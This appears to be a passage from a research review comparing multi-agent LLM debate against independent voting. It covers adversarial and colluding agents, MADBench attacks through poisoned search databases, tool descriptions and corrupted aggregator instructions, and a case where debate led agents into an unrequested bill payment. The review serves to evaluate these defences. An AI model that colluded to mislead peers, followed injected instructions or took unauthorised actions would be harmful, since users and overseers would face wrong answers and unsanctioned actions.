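| GPT-3.5 | 47 | 23 | 56 | 31 | 24 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 18 | 48 | 26 | 20 | 59 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 41 | 27 | 49 | 35 | 23 | 47 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 44 | 33 | 53 | 40 | 27 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 67 | 74 | 73 | 30 | 22 |

Discussion seriously hurt the performance of the four weaker models. GPT-3.5's majority vote lost 24 points during discussion, on top of the loss caused by the adversary's vote, and its honest agents became much less accurate. A vote on the first answers would have been better and needed only three calls. These results are good evidence for the study's conclusion about these models, and stronger than the headline fall.

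The result was different for GPT-4o. Its final accuracy also fell when an adversary took part, although less than the other models' did, and Amayuelas and colleagues count it among the models that declined. But on average, discussion did not change the accuracy of its majority, which rose by 9 points on the legal questions and fell by about 6 on both MMLU and the medical questions. GPT-4o's overall decline therefore seems to come from losing a vote, with little sign of successful persuasion.

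The honest agents' own accuracy is the most reliable of these measures because it excludes the adversary's vote. Agreement is less reliable because it also changes when the adversary changes its answer. GPT-4o's adversary gave the correct answer in 20% of its first responses and 9% of its last. That drop would have lowered its agreement with the honest agents even if they had ignored it.

None of the three measures separates the adversary's influence from the ordinary effects of discussion. Separating them would require subtracting the change between the same two rounds in a debate among three honest agents. Earlier experiments suggest this correction would usually be small compared with GPT-3.5's loss, although discussion sometimes sharply lowered accuracy on arithmetic.

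### More agents and more rounds

Amayuelas and colleagues also varied group size and debate length on TruthfulQA. With one honest agent and one adversary, accuracy was close to zero, as expected under majority voting, since the one honest vote can at best force a tie. Accuracy rose as the group grew to six agents, but it still fell by a similar amount from the first round to the last.

Both patterns make sense once the effect of losing a vote is separated from the effect of persuasion. If one of five voters is fixed on the wrong answer and the other four are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.819. With three voters, one of them fixed on the wrong answer, the probability is 0.64. Adding honest agents therefore reduces the weight of the wrong vote even if every agent remains as easy to persuade as before. Colluding adversaries would weaken this protection.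 Running the debate for up to nine rounds did not help the agents recover. Warning the honest agents that others might try to mislead them improved accuracy for most but not all models.

Voting can dilute a bad input only if some of the voters don't receive it. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2026) tested plain voting on mathematics questions containing typing errors or stray punctuation, with between one and 25 samples from each of six models. Every sample read the same damaged question. Adding samples raised accuracy, with most of the gain coming by the fifth, but at every sample count accuracy remained lower than on questions without errors.

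Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) argue in *When collaboration fails* that the benefits of debate depend on a rarely questioned assumption that all agents act honestly. Voting depends on the same assumption, as the fall from 0.896 to 0.64 shows. A larger loss under debate than under voting would count against debate in particular, and GPT-3.5 had such a loss.

### A learned network that lost two questions

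Another way to protect a team is to control whose responses each agent reads. *Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy that chooses each agent's connections in every round. An agent can work alone, send its response to everyone, question one other agent, collect everyone's responses, pass its work to the next agent for checking, or exchange responses with a partner. The training rewards correct answers and penalises token use. After the last round, a separate decision agent reads the responses and produces the final answer.

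In a robustness test on MMLU-Pro questions, one of the three agents in each team was replaced with an adversary that deliberately gave wrong answers. All the teams used GPT-OSS-120B. Agent Q-Mix's accuracy fell from 92.86% to 90.00%, a loss of 2.86 points. The original debate protocol lost 8.57 points. GPTSwarm, which optimises the connections between agents, and AutoGen, a software framework for agent teams, each lost 10.00 points.

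The test had only 70 questions, so these losses amount to two questions for Agent Q-Mix, six for debate and seven each for GPTSwarm and AutoGen. A difference of four or five questions could easily be due to chance. Agent Q-Mix has a clear lead in accuracy under attack, but it had most of that lead before the adversary was added, when debate scored 78.57% and GPTSwarm and AutoGen both scored 81.43%.

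Jiang and colleagues compared their method with a single direct response, debate, six methods that adapt the connections between agents, and four commercial frameworks. They did not include an independent vote, with or without an adversary. They report that the learned policy reduced the adversary's outgoing connections and that the other agents communicated more with each other, although they give no figures for either change. An independent vote is an especially important baseline for this result because it isolates the adversary without training, as agents that answer separately never read the adversary's output.

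The missing vote baseline cannot be calculated from the model's accuracy on its own, 74.29%, because it also depends on how often samples err on the same questions. If two honest samples each had a 74.29% chance of being right on every question, independently of each other, both would be right only 55% of the time. If they were always right or wrong on the same questions, their majority would stay at 74.29% and the adversary would not lower it. In that second case, even a loss of two questions by the learned team would be larger than the vote's loss, though the team's final accuracy would still be much higher.

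The same baseline can also show that a debate is less fragile than it looks. In the example with honest voters who are right 80% of the time, suppose a debate with one adversary ends at 0.70. That is almost 20 points below an honest vote, but six points above the 0.64 that three separate voters reach when one of them is the adversary, so discussion would have helped the group recover part of its loss.

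## Attacks on debate measured against one agent

Researchers can also judge a debate by running the same attack on a single agent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MADBench*, a security benchmark with 356 tasks and 3,958 test cases. Debate usually weakened attacks meant to cause a wrong answer and strengthened most attacks on tasks where agents could act. Voting without any discussion could produce much of both results.

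### The amplification factor

Each debate has five agents and an aggregator, all running on GPT-4o by default. The aggregator prepares the task, and the agents exchange answers once. The aggregator then reads their final responses, including the reasoning and evidence, and writes the group's answer itself instead of having a program count votes. This process takes at least twelve model calls. Only the aggregator can change files, send messages or move money.

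The tasks are 200 questions, 100 harmful requests and 56 workspace tasks, in which agents use simulated email, files, calendars and bank accounts. Each of the six families of attack corrupts a different target: the task itself, a file or message, the documents in an agent's search database, the description of a tool, the instructions of some agents, or the aggregator.

For answers, the attack success rate is the percentage of tasks that the system gets right without the attack and wrong with it. For actions, the measure is the percentage of tasks with at least one unauthorised read or write. The amplification factor divides the debate's rate by the single agent's:

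amplification factor = attack's rate against the debate ÷ attack's rate against one agent

A factor below 1 means debate did better than one agent, and above 1 means it did worse. The last two families have no factor because a single agent has no peers or aggregator to corrupt.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, used a similar ratio for ordinary failures and found that teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents with the same limit on total steps. One team design kept the agents separate but joined their outputs together instead of taking a vote, so the study cannot compare discussion with an independent vote, even though it matched compute.

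### Three poisoned databases out of five

The best-known result for debate in *MADBench* comes from factual questions with fabricated documents in the search database. The attack turned 60.4% of the debate's correct answers wrong, or 32 of 53. The amplification factor was 0.74, so the rate for a single agent was about 82%.

In *MADBench*, the single agent always had the fabricated documents in its database, but only three of the five debaters did. This dilution alone could make the group's error rate lower than the single agent's. An exposure-matched vote like Becker and colleagues' would have controlled for it, but *MADBench* doesn't include one.

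Suppose three of five samples are poisoned, each poisoned sample errs independently with probability s, and clean samples are always right. The majority is then wrong only if all three poisoned samples are wrong, which has probability s³. Dividing by the single agent's error rate, s, gives a factor of s², which is below 0.74 whenever s is below about 0.86.

If s is 0.82, separate votes would be wrong about 54% of the time, for a factor of 0.67. Debate, at 60.4%, would then do slightly worse than voting. Using ten samples, six of them poisoned, to match the debate's ten responses would lower the factor to about 0.61 if ties were broken at random.

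But if the poisoned samples always err together, the vote is wrong whenever they are, and the factor is 1. Debate would then have prevented about a quarter of the errors that voting allowed. The measured 0.74 lies between these two cases, so the missing vote result is needed to tell whether discussion helped or hurt. Even then, having only 53 questions would make a small difference hard to detect.

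The agents probably share some errors, since the attack puts the same fabricated documents in all three databases. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) also warns that one plausible argument can lead several agents to the same wrong option.

Even occasional shared failures make majority voting less reliable. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated the error rate of nine voters who never communicate and are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If a shared failure raises every voter's error rate to 80% in one case out of ten, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases overall, while a single voter's overall error rate rises only to 26%. The ratio of the majority's error rate to a single voter's therefore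 rises from about 0.10 to 0.45.

Attacks on tool descriptions give a fairer comparison, because all five agents share the same tools and are equally exposed. On factual questions, this attack turned 49.1% of the debate's correct answers wrong, which is 0.87 times the single agent's rate of about 56%. If every question carried that 56% risk, a majority vote of five independent answers would be wrong 62% of the time, so debate would have done better than voting. This is modest evidence for debate, because its lead over the single agent is only about four questions, and voting could do better than calculated here if the risk varies between questions.

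### Five chances to break a rule

On workspace tasks, 11 of the 12 factors for attacks through files and messages were above 1. Every debater and the single agent had access to the altered content, so exposure was equal. But the measure of unauthorised actions counts a failure if any agent breaks a rule, and a debate has five agents.

If each agent has a 10% chance of breaking a rule, the chance that at least one of five independent agents does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. That would give an amplification factor of 4.1 without any communication. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives the general limit for failures of this kind, which is a factor of n for n independent agents. The factor approaches n as violations become rarer. At 50% per agent, the chance that at least one of five breaks the rule is 96.9%, a factor of 1.94.

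The table applies this calculation to the workspace results. The single agent's rates are the debate's rates divided by the published factors. All figures except the factors are percentages of tasks with at least one unauthorised action.

| Aim of the attack | One agent | Debate | Factor | Five separate agents, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | 21.4 | 37.5 | 1.75 | 70.1 |
| Higher cost | 23.2 | 69.6 | 3.00 | 73.3 |
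| Unauthorised read | 50.0 | 96.4 | 1.93 | 96.9 |
| Unauthorised write | 64.3 | 78.6 | 1.22 | 99.4 |

For attacks aimed at unauthorised reads, the debate's rate is almost exactly what five separate agents would produce. The other three rates are lower than those calculated for separate agents, so none of these factors shows by itself that discussion spread the attack. The calculation is less suitable for writes, because only the aggregator can make them.

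It also assumes that violations are independent, but some tasks are probably riskier than others for every agent. Repeated attacks on a single model show how large the effect of dependence can be. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material the model reads) succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 17.8% of single attempts when the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach that rate. Five separate agents might therefore break rules less often than the table suggests, in which case discussion would account for more of the increase. A direct test would run five agents separately on the same tasks and count any violation.

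The measure also treats very different actions alike. In one debate, the aggregator returned the correct answer but also saved it in a file that nobody had asked for, and this unauthorised write counts the same as an unauthorised payment. On some factual questions, the factor is infinite because the single agent never took an unauthorised action. The measure doesn't subtract violations that happen without an attack.

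### Two recommendations that became five

In one workspace case, discussion did make an attack worse. In a banking task, the user asked only for an address update. The attack led agents to open an unrelated bill containing an ordinary request for payment. A single agent read the bill but only updated the address.

Of the five agents in the debate, two initially recommended paying the bill, one called it unrelated, one thought it might be relevant, and one recommended only the address update. After reading one another's responses, all five recommended paying, and the aggregator made the payment.

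Only two of the five first responses supported payment, so a majority vote would have rejected it. Discussion then made support unanimous. This harmful change is an effect of the agents' interaction, and their number cannot explain it.

Liu and colleagues do not report how often this happens. They also have no reflection control, so some agents might have changed their recommendations just by reconsidering the task. But the fifth agent first rejected payment and later called both actions essential. The other agents' recommendations are the most obvious reason for that change.

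### Colluding agents

In another test, some agents were told to support the same wrong answer. The table shows the results for factual questions. The last column shows the result a plain majority vote would give if these colluders always gave the agreed wrong answer and the honest agents were always right.

| Colluding agents out of five | Correct answers turned wrong | Honest correct agents converted | Vote turned wrong, calculated |
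|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.81% | 2.14% | 0% |
| 2 | 16.98% | 0.75% | 0% |
| 3 | 28.30% | 3.26% | 100% |

With three colluders, the system kept the correct answer more than 70% of the time, while a plain vote would have lost it every time. With one or two colluders, the system lost some correct answers that a plain vote would have kept if the honest agents were reliable. Some answers change between runs for other reasons, but probably not often enough to explain these losses. When three compromised agents pursued other aims, such as raising costs, only 1.9% to 3.8% of correct answers became wrong.

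*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that a rule that uses only the final answers, and treats all agents and all answers alike, cannot protect against both a corrupted minority and a slight corrupted majority. Suppose three agents answer A and two answer B. The answers look the same whether the three are honest or colluding. A rule that usually trusts the three is safe against two colluders but not against three. To do better, a system has to use other information, such as the agents' reasoning.

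*The Consensus Trap* also tests a method in which agents take turns extending one unfinished response, so an honest agent can correct a mistake before the group reaches an answer. The system produces several such responses and votes on them. The baseline is an independent vote with the same share of misled agents and the same cap on generated tokens. With five agents, the shared method was substantially more accurate when a majority were misled and about as accurate on average when a minority were, at least when the misleading text was a suggestion rather than an order. This is good evidence that shared reasoning can help, although a plain vote is easy to beat when most voters support the same wrong answer.

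In *MADBench*, few honest agents changed from a correct answer to a wrong one. That fits the earlier finding that a persuasive adversary had little effect on GPT-4o's honest agents. But the conversion rate may miss some of the influence of discussion, since the published definition doesn't make clear whether an agent that withdraws a correct answer counts as converted. When three agents colluded on a question about the highest-grossing film, both honest agents started with *Avatar*, the correct answer. After the exchange, one called the evidence inconclusive and the other ambiguous. Neither adopted the colluders' answer, *Avengers: Endgame*, but the aggregator did, because three agents agreed on it.

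More discussion made little difference. With three colluders, 28.30% of correct answers turned wrong after one exchange, 26.92% after two and 33.33% after three.

### Discussion or the aggregator

Liu and colleagues attribute much of debate's protection on factual questions to the aggregator, and one of their examples supports this. Five agents were asked which American experimental physicist won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics. Three answered John Clarke, the name in the fabricated documents they had received, and two correctly answered John Clauser. No agent changed its answer during the debate, but the aggregator overruled the majority and chose Clauser because it judged the evidence for Clarke unreliable.

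Discussion may have helped the aggregator decide, since one of the agents with a clean database used its second response to criticise the evidence for Clarke. But the aggregator also received reports from two agents with clean databases, while the single agent had only the poisoned one. Giving a single model the same reports would show whether the group needed to discuss them.

An aggregator can improve on voting without discussion. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, stored sets of eight independent answers to 16,278 questions and compared several ways of choosing from them. A majority vote was right 63.8% of the time. Combining the vote with a judge model's ranking of the reasoning raised this to about 71% using the same answers.

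The judge helped most when a minority of the model's answers to a question were correct. When more than five eighths were correct, following the judge's first choice instead of the vote lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. With colluding agents, the aggregator similarly helped most when the majority was wrong.

Ji and colleagues also tested discussion with a final judge on 2,450 medical questions. After one exchange of answers, five agents reached 42.2% accuracy, compared with 41.1% for a vote of five. Discussion and judging together therefore added only 1.1 percentage points, while using more than twice as many tokens as the vote.

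Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, measured the separate effects of discussion and aggregation in a system that assigns each document to a different agent. On 1,000 questions with contradictory documents, an aggregator working from the agents' independent answers reached 37.8% accuracy with Llama 3.3 70B. Allowing up to two further rounds of discussion raised this to 43.1%, so discussion helped even with an aggregator. After all the rounds, using the aggregator scored 19 points higher than joining the agents' answers together, but the joined answer was marked wrong if it contained any false answer. A majority vote would have been a harder baseline to beat.

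*MADBench* could make the same separation by comparing a full debate with a run that sends the agents' first answers directly to the aggregator. It tests one to three exchanges but does not test zero.

Relying on an aggregator also creates a single point of failure. When the attack corrupted the aggregator's instructions, it succeeded on every question where the goal was a wrong answer and every task where the goal was an unauthorised action. A program that counts votes would not be vulnerable to such instructions, although someone could still tamper with its code.

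Newer models resisted collusion much better. With three colluders, the share of correct answers that turned wrong fell from 28.30% with GPT-4o to 6.90% with GPT-5 and 3.28% with GPT-6 Astra. The last figure is two questions out of 61, about as many as might change by chance between runs. Three colluders would defeat a plain vote if they followed their instructions, so these models can support a system that resists a wrong majority.

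The newer models replaced the aggregator and all the agents at once, so the improvement may not come from better discussion. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) found that larger aggregators resisted deceptive agents better, though accuracy still fell considerably. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that its individual agents may also be harder to mislead. The colluding agents also ran on the newer models and may have been less likely to follow their corrupt instructions. Changing only the aggregator and reusing the agents' stored responses would show how much of the improvement comes from the aggregator.

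## Agents that reconsider alone, and how many independent opinions remain

Agents in a debate read one another's answers and also get another chance at the question, so debate can beat a vote over their first answers even if reading those answers didn't help. Batra and colleagues separated the two effects with a reflection control, in which each agent got the same prompt as a debating agent but without its peers' responses.

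If R is the accuracy of a majority vote among reflecting agents, debate's lead over the first vote splits into two parts:

D − V = (R − V) + (D − R)

R − V is the effect of thinking again, and D − R is the effect of having peers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, the entire gain over the first vote came from thinking again. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. Where they disagreed, each agent reconsidered, either alone or after reading its peers' answers and reasoning. Agents working alone changed 37% of their answers to the disputed questions. The first vote was right 76.2% of the time, and reflection and debate both reached 77.35%, though debate used 57% more tokens than reflection. If debate had been compared only with the first vote, discussion would have appeared to add about one point.

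The control equalises the number of calls, but debating agents still have longer prompts. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested whether prompt length matters by giving some teams of ten agents their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, debate scored 58.8%, reflection scored 61.0% and teams given unrelated reasoning scored 63.2%. Reflection also scored higher than debate in the other five combinations of model and benchmark, though Llama's differences could be due to chance. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as reflection.

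The best evidence that peers help comes from *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, which used open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Across 12 multiple-choice settings, reflection scored 1.4 to 4.8 points below debate when a tied vote counted as wrong. Most of debate's advantage came from settling ties, which are more common among reflecting agents. When ties earned the expected score of a random pick among the tied answers, reflection ranged from 1.6 points below debate to 0.4 above.

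### Small gains and more shared mistakes

Batra and colleagues built a set of 2,400 questions, divided equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer, which for many safety questions is a required behaviour such as refusing a harmful request. Three copies of the same model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma-4-E4B) answered independently and then exchanged answers over three rounds.

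The table gives percentages for non-numeric questions on which every agent's first and last answers were readable. Wrong unanimity means all three agents ended on the same wrong answer. The published results give only the differences for Gemma.

| Model | First vote | Debate | Gain | Wrong unanimity, reflection | Wrong unanimity, debate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.0 | 89.2 | +1.2 | 6.6 | 9.8 | +3.1 |
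| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3 | 77.8 | +0.5 | 11.8 | 19.2 | +7.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | – | – | +1.2 | – | – | +3.6 |

Llama's gain in accuracy is inconclusive. Its accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions but fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions, which matter most for correcting false claims. On those knowledge questions, wrong unanimity was 22.9% after debate, compared with 11.0% after reflection. The accuracy gains for Qwen and Gemma are also inconclusive when measured against reflection instead of the first vote. Llama did better on that comparison only because reconsidering alone made it less accurate.

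The table also implies that few of debate's mistakes came with visible dissent. Qwen's debates ended in the wrong answer on 10.8% of questions, and all three agents agreed on that answer on 9.8% of questions, or about nine in ten of the mistakes. For Llama, the share is 86%.

All three models are small, and these figures may not carry over to the leading models of late 2026.

### Three votes against twelve calls

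Batra and colleagues describe the first vote as "equal-compute" and "compute-matched", but it matches the debate in number of agents, not compute. The vote counts three answers, while the debate makes twelve calls. Matching the number of calls would require twelve samples, and matching total tokens, including rereading, would require about 34 if responses are four times as long as questions. Neither the main results nor the appendices include a vote of more than three answers.

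Without a vote over more samples, nobody can tell whether debate's lead of about one point would remain at equal compute. In the 2023 recount, going from three samples to nine raised voting accuracy by 5.7 points. Newer models may gain much less, but a gain of 1.2 points would erase the lead.

Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, compared a somewhat larger vote, of five independent samples, with a nine-call procedure on medical questions. In the procedure, three agents with specialist roles analyse a question, another call summarises their analyses, and the agents revise their answers after reading the summary. A last call chooses the final answer. On US medical licensing questions, the vote beat the procedure by 3.1 points with Qwen3-32B and by 4.4 with Llama 3.1 8B. Its 0.9-point lead with Llama 3.3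 70B was inconclusive, and there was no clear difference on Vietnamese medical questions. The agents shared only short excerpts of their reasoning, so a full debate might have done better.

The missing vote does not weaken the finding about wrong unanimity, because debate and reflection both made twelve calls.

Unreadable answers are a separate problem. Batra and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens per response because Qwen3.5-9B ran out before answering in 28–50% of responses at the 512-token limit used by Choi and colleagues. This makes it more likely that the short limit contributed to debate's sharp losses on arithmetic in the earlier study, although that study used an older Qwen model. Some answers were still unreadable at the higher limit, mostly in the first round. Counting them as wrong would have increased debate's apparent lead over the vote to about three points, so excluding those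 questions was fairer.

It may also have left out hard questions. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven different models judge whether 600 programs were correct, and dropped a program whenever a judge's verdict was unreadable. The judges had initially split 4–3 on 31.1% of the programs dropped after one round of debate, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. One model produced most of the unreadable verdicts, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere. Still, accuracy measured only on questions where every verdict is readable is probably accuracy on the easier part of a test.

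### The same decisions with less warning

A group's accuracy can stay the same while its agreement becomes less informative. Suppose three agents answer 100 questions. They agree on 70 and are right on 66 of those. They split 2–1 on the other 30, and the majority is right on 18, so the vote is right on 84 questions in total.

Now suppose that every dissenter joins the majority after a discussion. The group is still right on 84 questions, but it is unanimous on all 100. Before the discussion, a unanimous answer was right 94% of the time, and someone who checked the 30 split questions would have found 12 of the 16 mistakes. Afterwards, a unanimous answer is right 84% of the time, and there are no split votes to help locate the mistakes.

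Batra and colleagues found that, among debating groups that began split 2–1 and ended unanimous, 73–83% settled on the original majority's answer. For Qwen and Gemma, that share was about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. When Qwen's first majority was wrong, all three agents ended up agreeing on that wrong answer 76% of the time after debate and 54% after reflection. For Llama, the figures were 76% and 43%. This pattern resembles the martingale explanation of debate, in which agents move towards one another but not, on average, towards the truth.

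Nguyen and colleagues measured how well agreement among agents predicted correct answers. On the US licensing questions, unanimous answers were right 81–94% of the time if the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58–63% of the time if they had begun split 2–1. Lone dissenters with the correct answer switched to the majority's wrong one in 59–72% of cases. The study also paired wrong answers with right ones and compared how much agreement each had, counting ties as half. The wrong answer had less agreement in 62–69% of pairs before consultation and 54–57% afterwards, where 50% would be chance level.

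Shu's results on 291 programs are less dramatic than they look, because disagreement among the judges was a poor warning of error even before discussion. The judges' majority was wrong 24 times before discussion and 22 times after three rounds, while unanimous mistakes rose from 8 to 22. Before discussion, the majority was wrong on 9% of the roughly 176 programs that split the judges and 7% of those they agreed on. Disagreement was more useful on the full set of 600, where the majority was right on 65.3% of the 4–3 splits and 85.5% of the rest.

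Shu also found that agreement can rise without any interaction between judges. When each judge reconsidered 280 programs alone, unanimity rose from 43.2% to 83.6%, an increase about four fifths as large as the one from debate. Batra and colleagues found much less convergence. After twelve rounds of reflection, only about 36% of initially divided groups were unanimous, compared with 94–99% after debate. Sampling temperature may explain part of the difference, since Shu's judges ran at zero and Batra and colleagues' agents ran at 1.0, where random variation makes separate agents' answers more likely to differ.

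### Effective independent voters

The loss of independence can be expressed as a number of voters. Score each agent 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between two agents' scores. If one agent's score has variance v, the average score of three agents has variance v(1 + 2ρ)/3. The average of n independent voters has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective independent voters:

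n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Three agents count as three independent voters if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), as 1.5 if ρ is 0.5, and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). The formula is based on the spread of the average score, so it is only a rough guide to how often a majority will be right.

Batra and colleagues applied this calculation to questions on which the first answers differed. After twelve rounds of debate, three agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters (a correlation of 0.97 to 0.90). After twelve rounds of reflection, they were worth 1.70 to 2.10 (a correlation of 0.38 to 0.21).

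Those figures overstate how independent reflecting agents usually are, because the selection leaves out every question on which the three agents agreed at first. Across all questions with a reference answer, the three debating agents were equivalent to 1.07 independent voters after three rounds with each model, while the reflecting agents were equivalent to 1.27 to 1.62, depending on the model. Debate still reduces independence, but the agents were already far from independent without it.

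Using different models does not solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, without communicating, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation, ρ, was 0.39. By the general formula for k voters, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters, and adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Unanimity among separate samples or models is better evidence than unanimity after a debate, but it is still much weaker than several independent confirmations.

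### Answers fixed on reading

If agents checked their peers' claims by working through them, any change of answer should happen while they write their reasoning. Batra and colleagues tested this on responses in which an agent changed its answer. They stopped the agent after it had read its peers' responses but before it had written anything, forced it to choose an option, and counted how often it already chose the new answer.

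In 65.4% of the answer changes Qwen made during debate, and 22.3% of those it made during reflection, the new answer was already its preferred choice before it wrote its explanation. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. Some gap is expected, because a reflecting agent reads nothing new and its changes have to come mostly from what it writes. The debate figures matter more, because they mean that for roughly half to two thirds of those changes, the written explanation is poor evidence that a check led to the change.

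This doesn't mean that agents copied answers and ignored the arguments. When Batra and colleagues showed Qwen either its peers' final answers alone or their reasoning alone, the reasoning had about twice as much influence. A model can respond to an argument as it reads, but it can respond the same way to a plausible argument for a false claim, and may then write a justification for that claim.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that even without debate, single models often settle on an answer well before they finish reasoning. Arithmetic seems to be different. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that on GSM8K, small Qwen models could give the correct answer after the first step in fewer than 5% of the cases they eventually got right. Batra and colleagues left out numeric questions because their test needs a list of options, so their result should not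 be extended to calculations.

Agents' beliefs about a peer also affect whether they adopt its answer. Describing the peer as having a strong track record instead of a poor one multiplied the odds of choosing its answer over the agent's own by about 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Calling it a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public had a much smaller effect. Trusting a peer with a good record is usually sensible, but it does not protect an agent when that peer has just read a false passage.

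### What unanimity reveals about a false claim

Suppose three agents finish a discussion agreeing that a claim is true. The final vote is the same whether they examined the claim and found good support, or two of them believed it from the start and the third gave way.

Shu's experiment with invented peers shows that agents may agree with others after little checking. The judges saw verdicts that a program had drawn at random, with stock justifications that fitted any piece of code. Of the verdicts they then changed, 89.5% moved towards the invented majority.

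The votes cast before discussion are therefore worth keeping. Nguyen and colleagues had Qwen3-32B's consultations answer the 80% of licensing questions with the most agreement and refer the rest to a clinician. The error rate on the answered questions was 10.2% when they measured agreement by the first votes and 15.5% when they used the votes after consultation. Any outside check should also come early. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running each program on a fifth of its tests. This could correct the panel's decision on two programs before discussion, but it changed no decisions after one round of debate because almost every vote was by then too lopsided for one ballot to change the result.

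## Evidence divided among agents, against one model that holds all of it

An independent vote is a demanding baseline when every agent could answer the question alone. When each agent holds only part of the evidence, almost any useful exchange of facts will beat the vote, because sampling an agent again does not supply the facts it lacks. A harder comparison is to give one model all the evidence and measure how close the group comes to matching that model's performance.

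### Shared facts that point the wrong way

Psychologists study this situation with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone shares favour a wrong option and facts held by single members favour the right one. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts the design to language models. In one of its tasks, four community leaders must evacuate a village to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by road or on foot. North Hill looks like the worst choice because all four know that West City and East Town are ready to receive people, that a mudslide has blocked the road to North Hill, and that the elderly and children may need help walking.

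Each leader also has one private fact. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that the truck has reported a fire blocking all traffic. The first two facts together rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, so the villagers have to walk up North Hill.

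Without discussion, adding votes only lowers accuracy here, because each vote is more likely to be wrong than right.

Li and colleagues began with nine tasks, but the version they published at ICML 2026, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models on HiddenBench, a new benchmark of 65 tasks. Groups reached 30.1% accuracy, while single agents with all the facts reached 80.7%.

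Nearly all the tasks have three options, so guessing would score about 33%, slightly more than the groups did. Discussion still helped, because the shared facts had misled the agents, and the models scored only between 8.2% and 21.7% before talking. Some of the gap between fully informed and partly informed agents comes from how the tasks were chosen. When generating tasks automatically, Li and colleagues screened out those that a fully informed agent solved less than about 80% of the time and those that partly informed agents solved more than about 20% of the time. The finding is therefore where the groups scored within that gap, rather than the size of the gap itself.

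Anthropic ran a similar test in August 2026, with 400 episodes per model. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two investments, and then voted. The right option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Claude Mythos 5 and in 17–36% with the other models. Single agents with all the facts scored near 100%, so weak individual reasoning cannot explain the low group scores. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the right option a majority 31% of the time, since a two–two tie is not a majority. With most models, groups scored around or below chance, but Mythos 5's result suggests that this is not a fixed limit of language models.

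### Facts that nobody states

According to Li and colleagues, the agents fail because they do not recognise that a peer may have information it has not yet mentioned. They settle early on the answer the shared facts suggest, and the private facts never come up.

The prompts may have encouraged this, because they did not tell agents that their information differed and asked them to keep each message to one or two sentences. But changing the prompts only partly solved the problem. Accuracy was 36.7% when agents knew that they held different facts, 46.7% when they were told to share everything, and 49.2% when the group included one dissenter. Forcing every agent to disclose its facts raised accuracy to 96.7%. Adding a secretary to summarise the discussion left it at 10.0%, perhaps because the discussion contained little useful information. The problem persisted in groups of three to seven agents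 and was worse in larger groups.

In the nine-task version of the study, changing the prompt from very cooperative to very combative raised the share of individual agents that ended on the right answer from 17.8% to 33.9%. But no group reached a correct majority under the most combative prompt.

In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) reran HiddenBench with three models to find where the evidence was lost. After each discussion, the same model answered again as a separate reader, using different notes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

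| Model | Group vote | Reader with full transcript | Reader with no notes | Reader with all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6 | 22.1 | 33.8 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8 | 33.8 | 36.9 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.6 | 25.6 | 35.9 | 89.7 |

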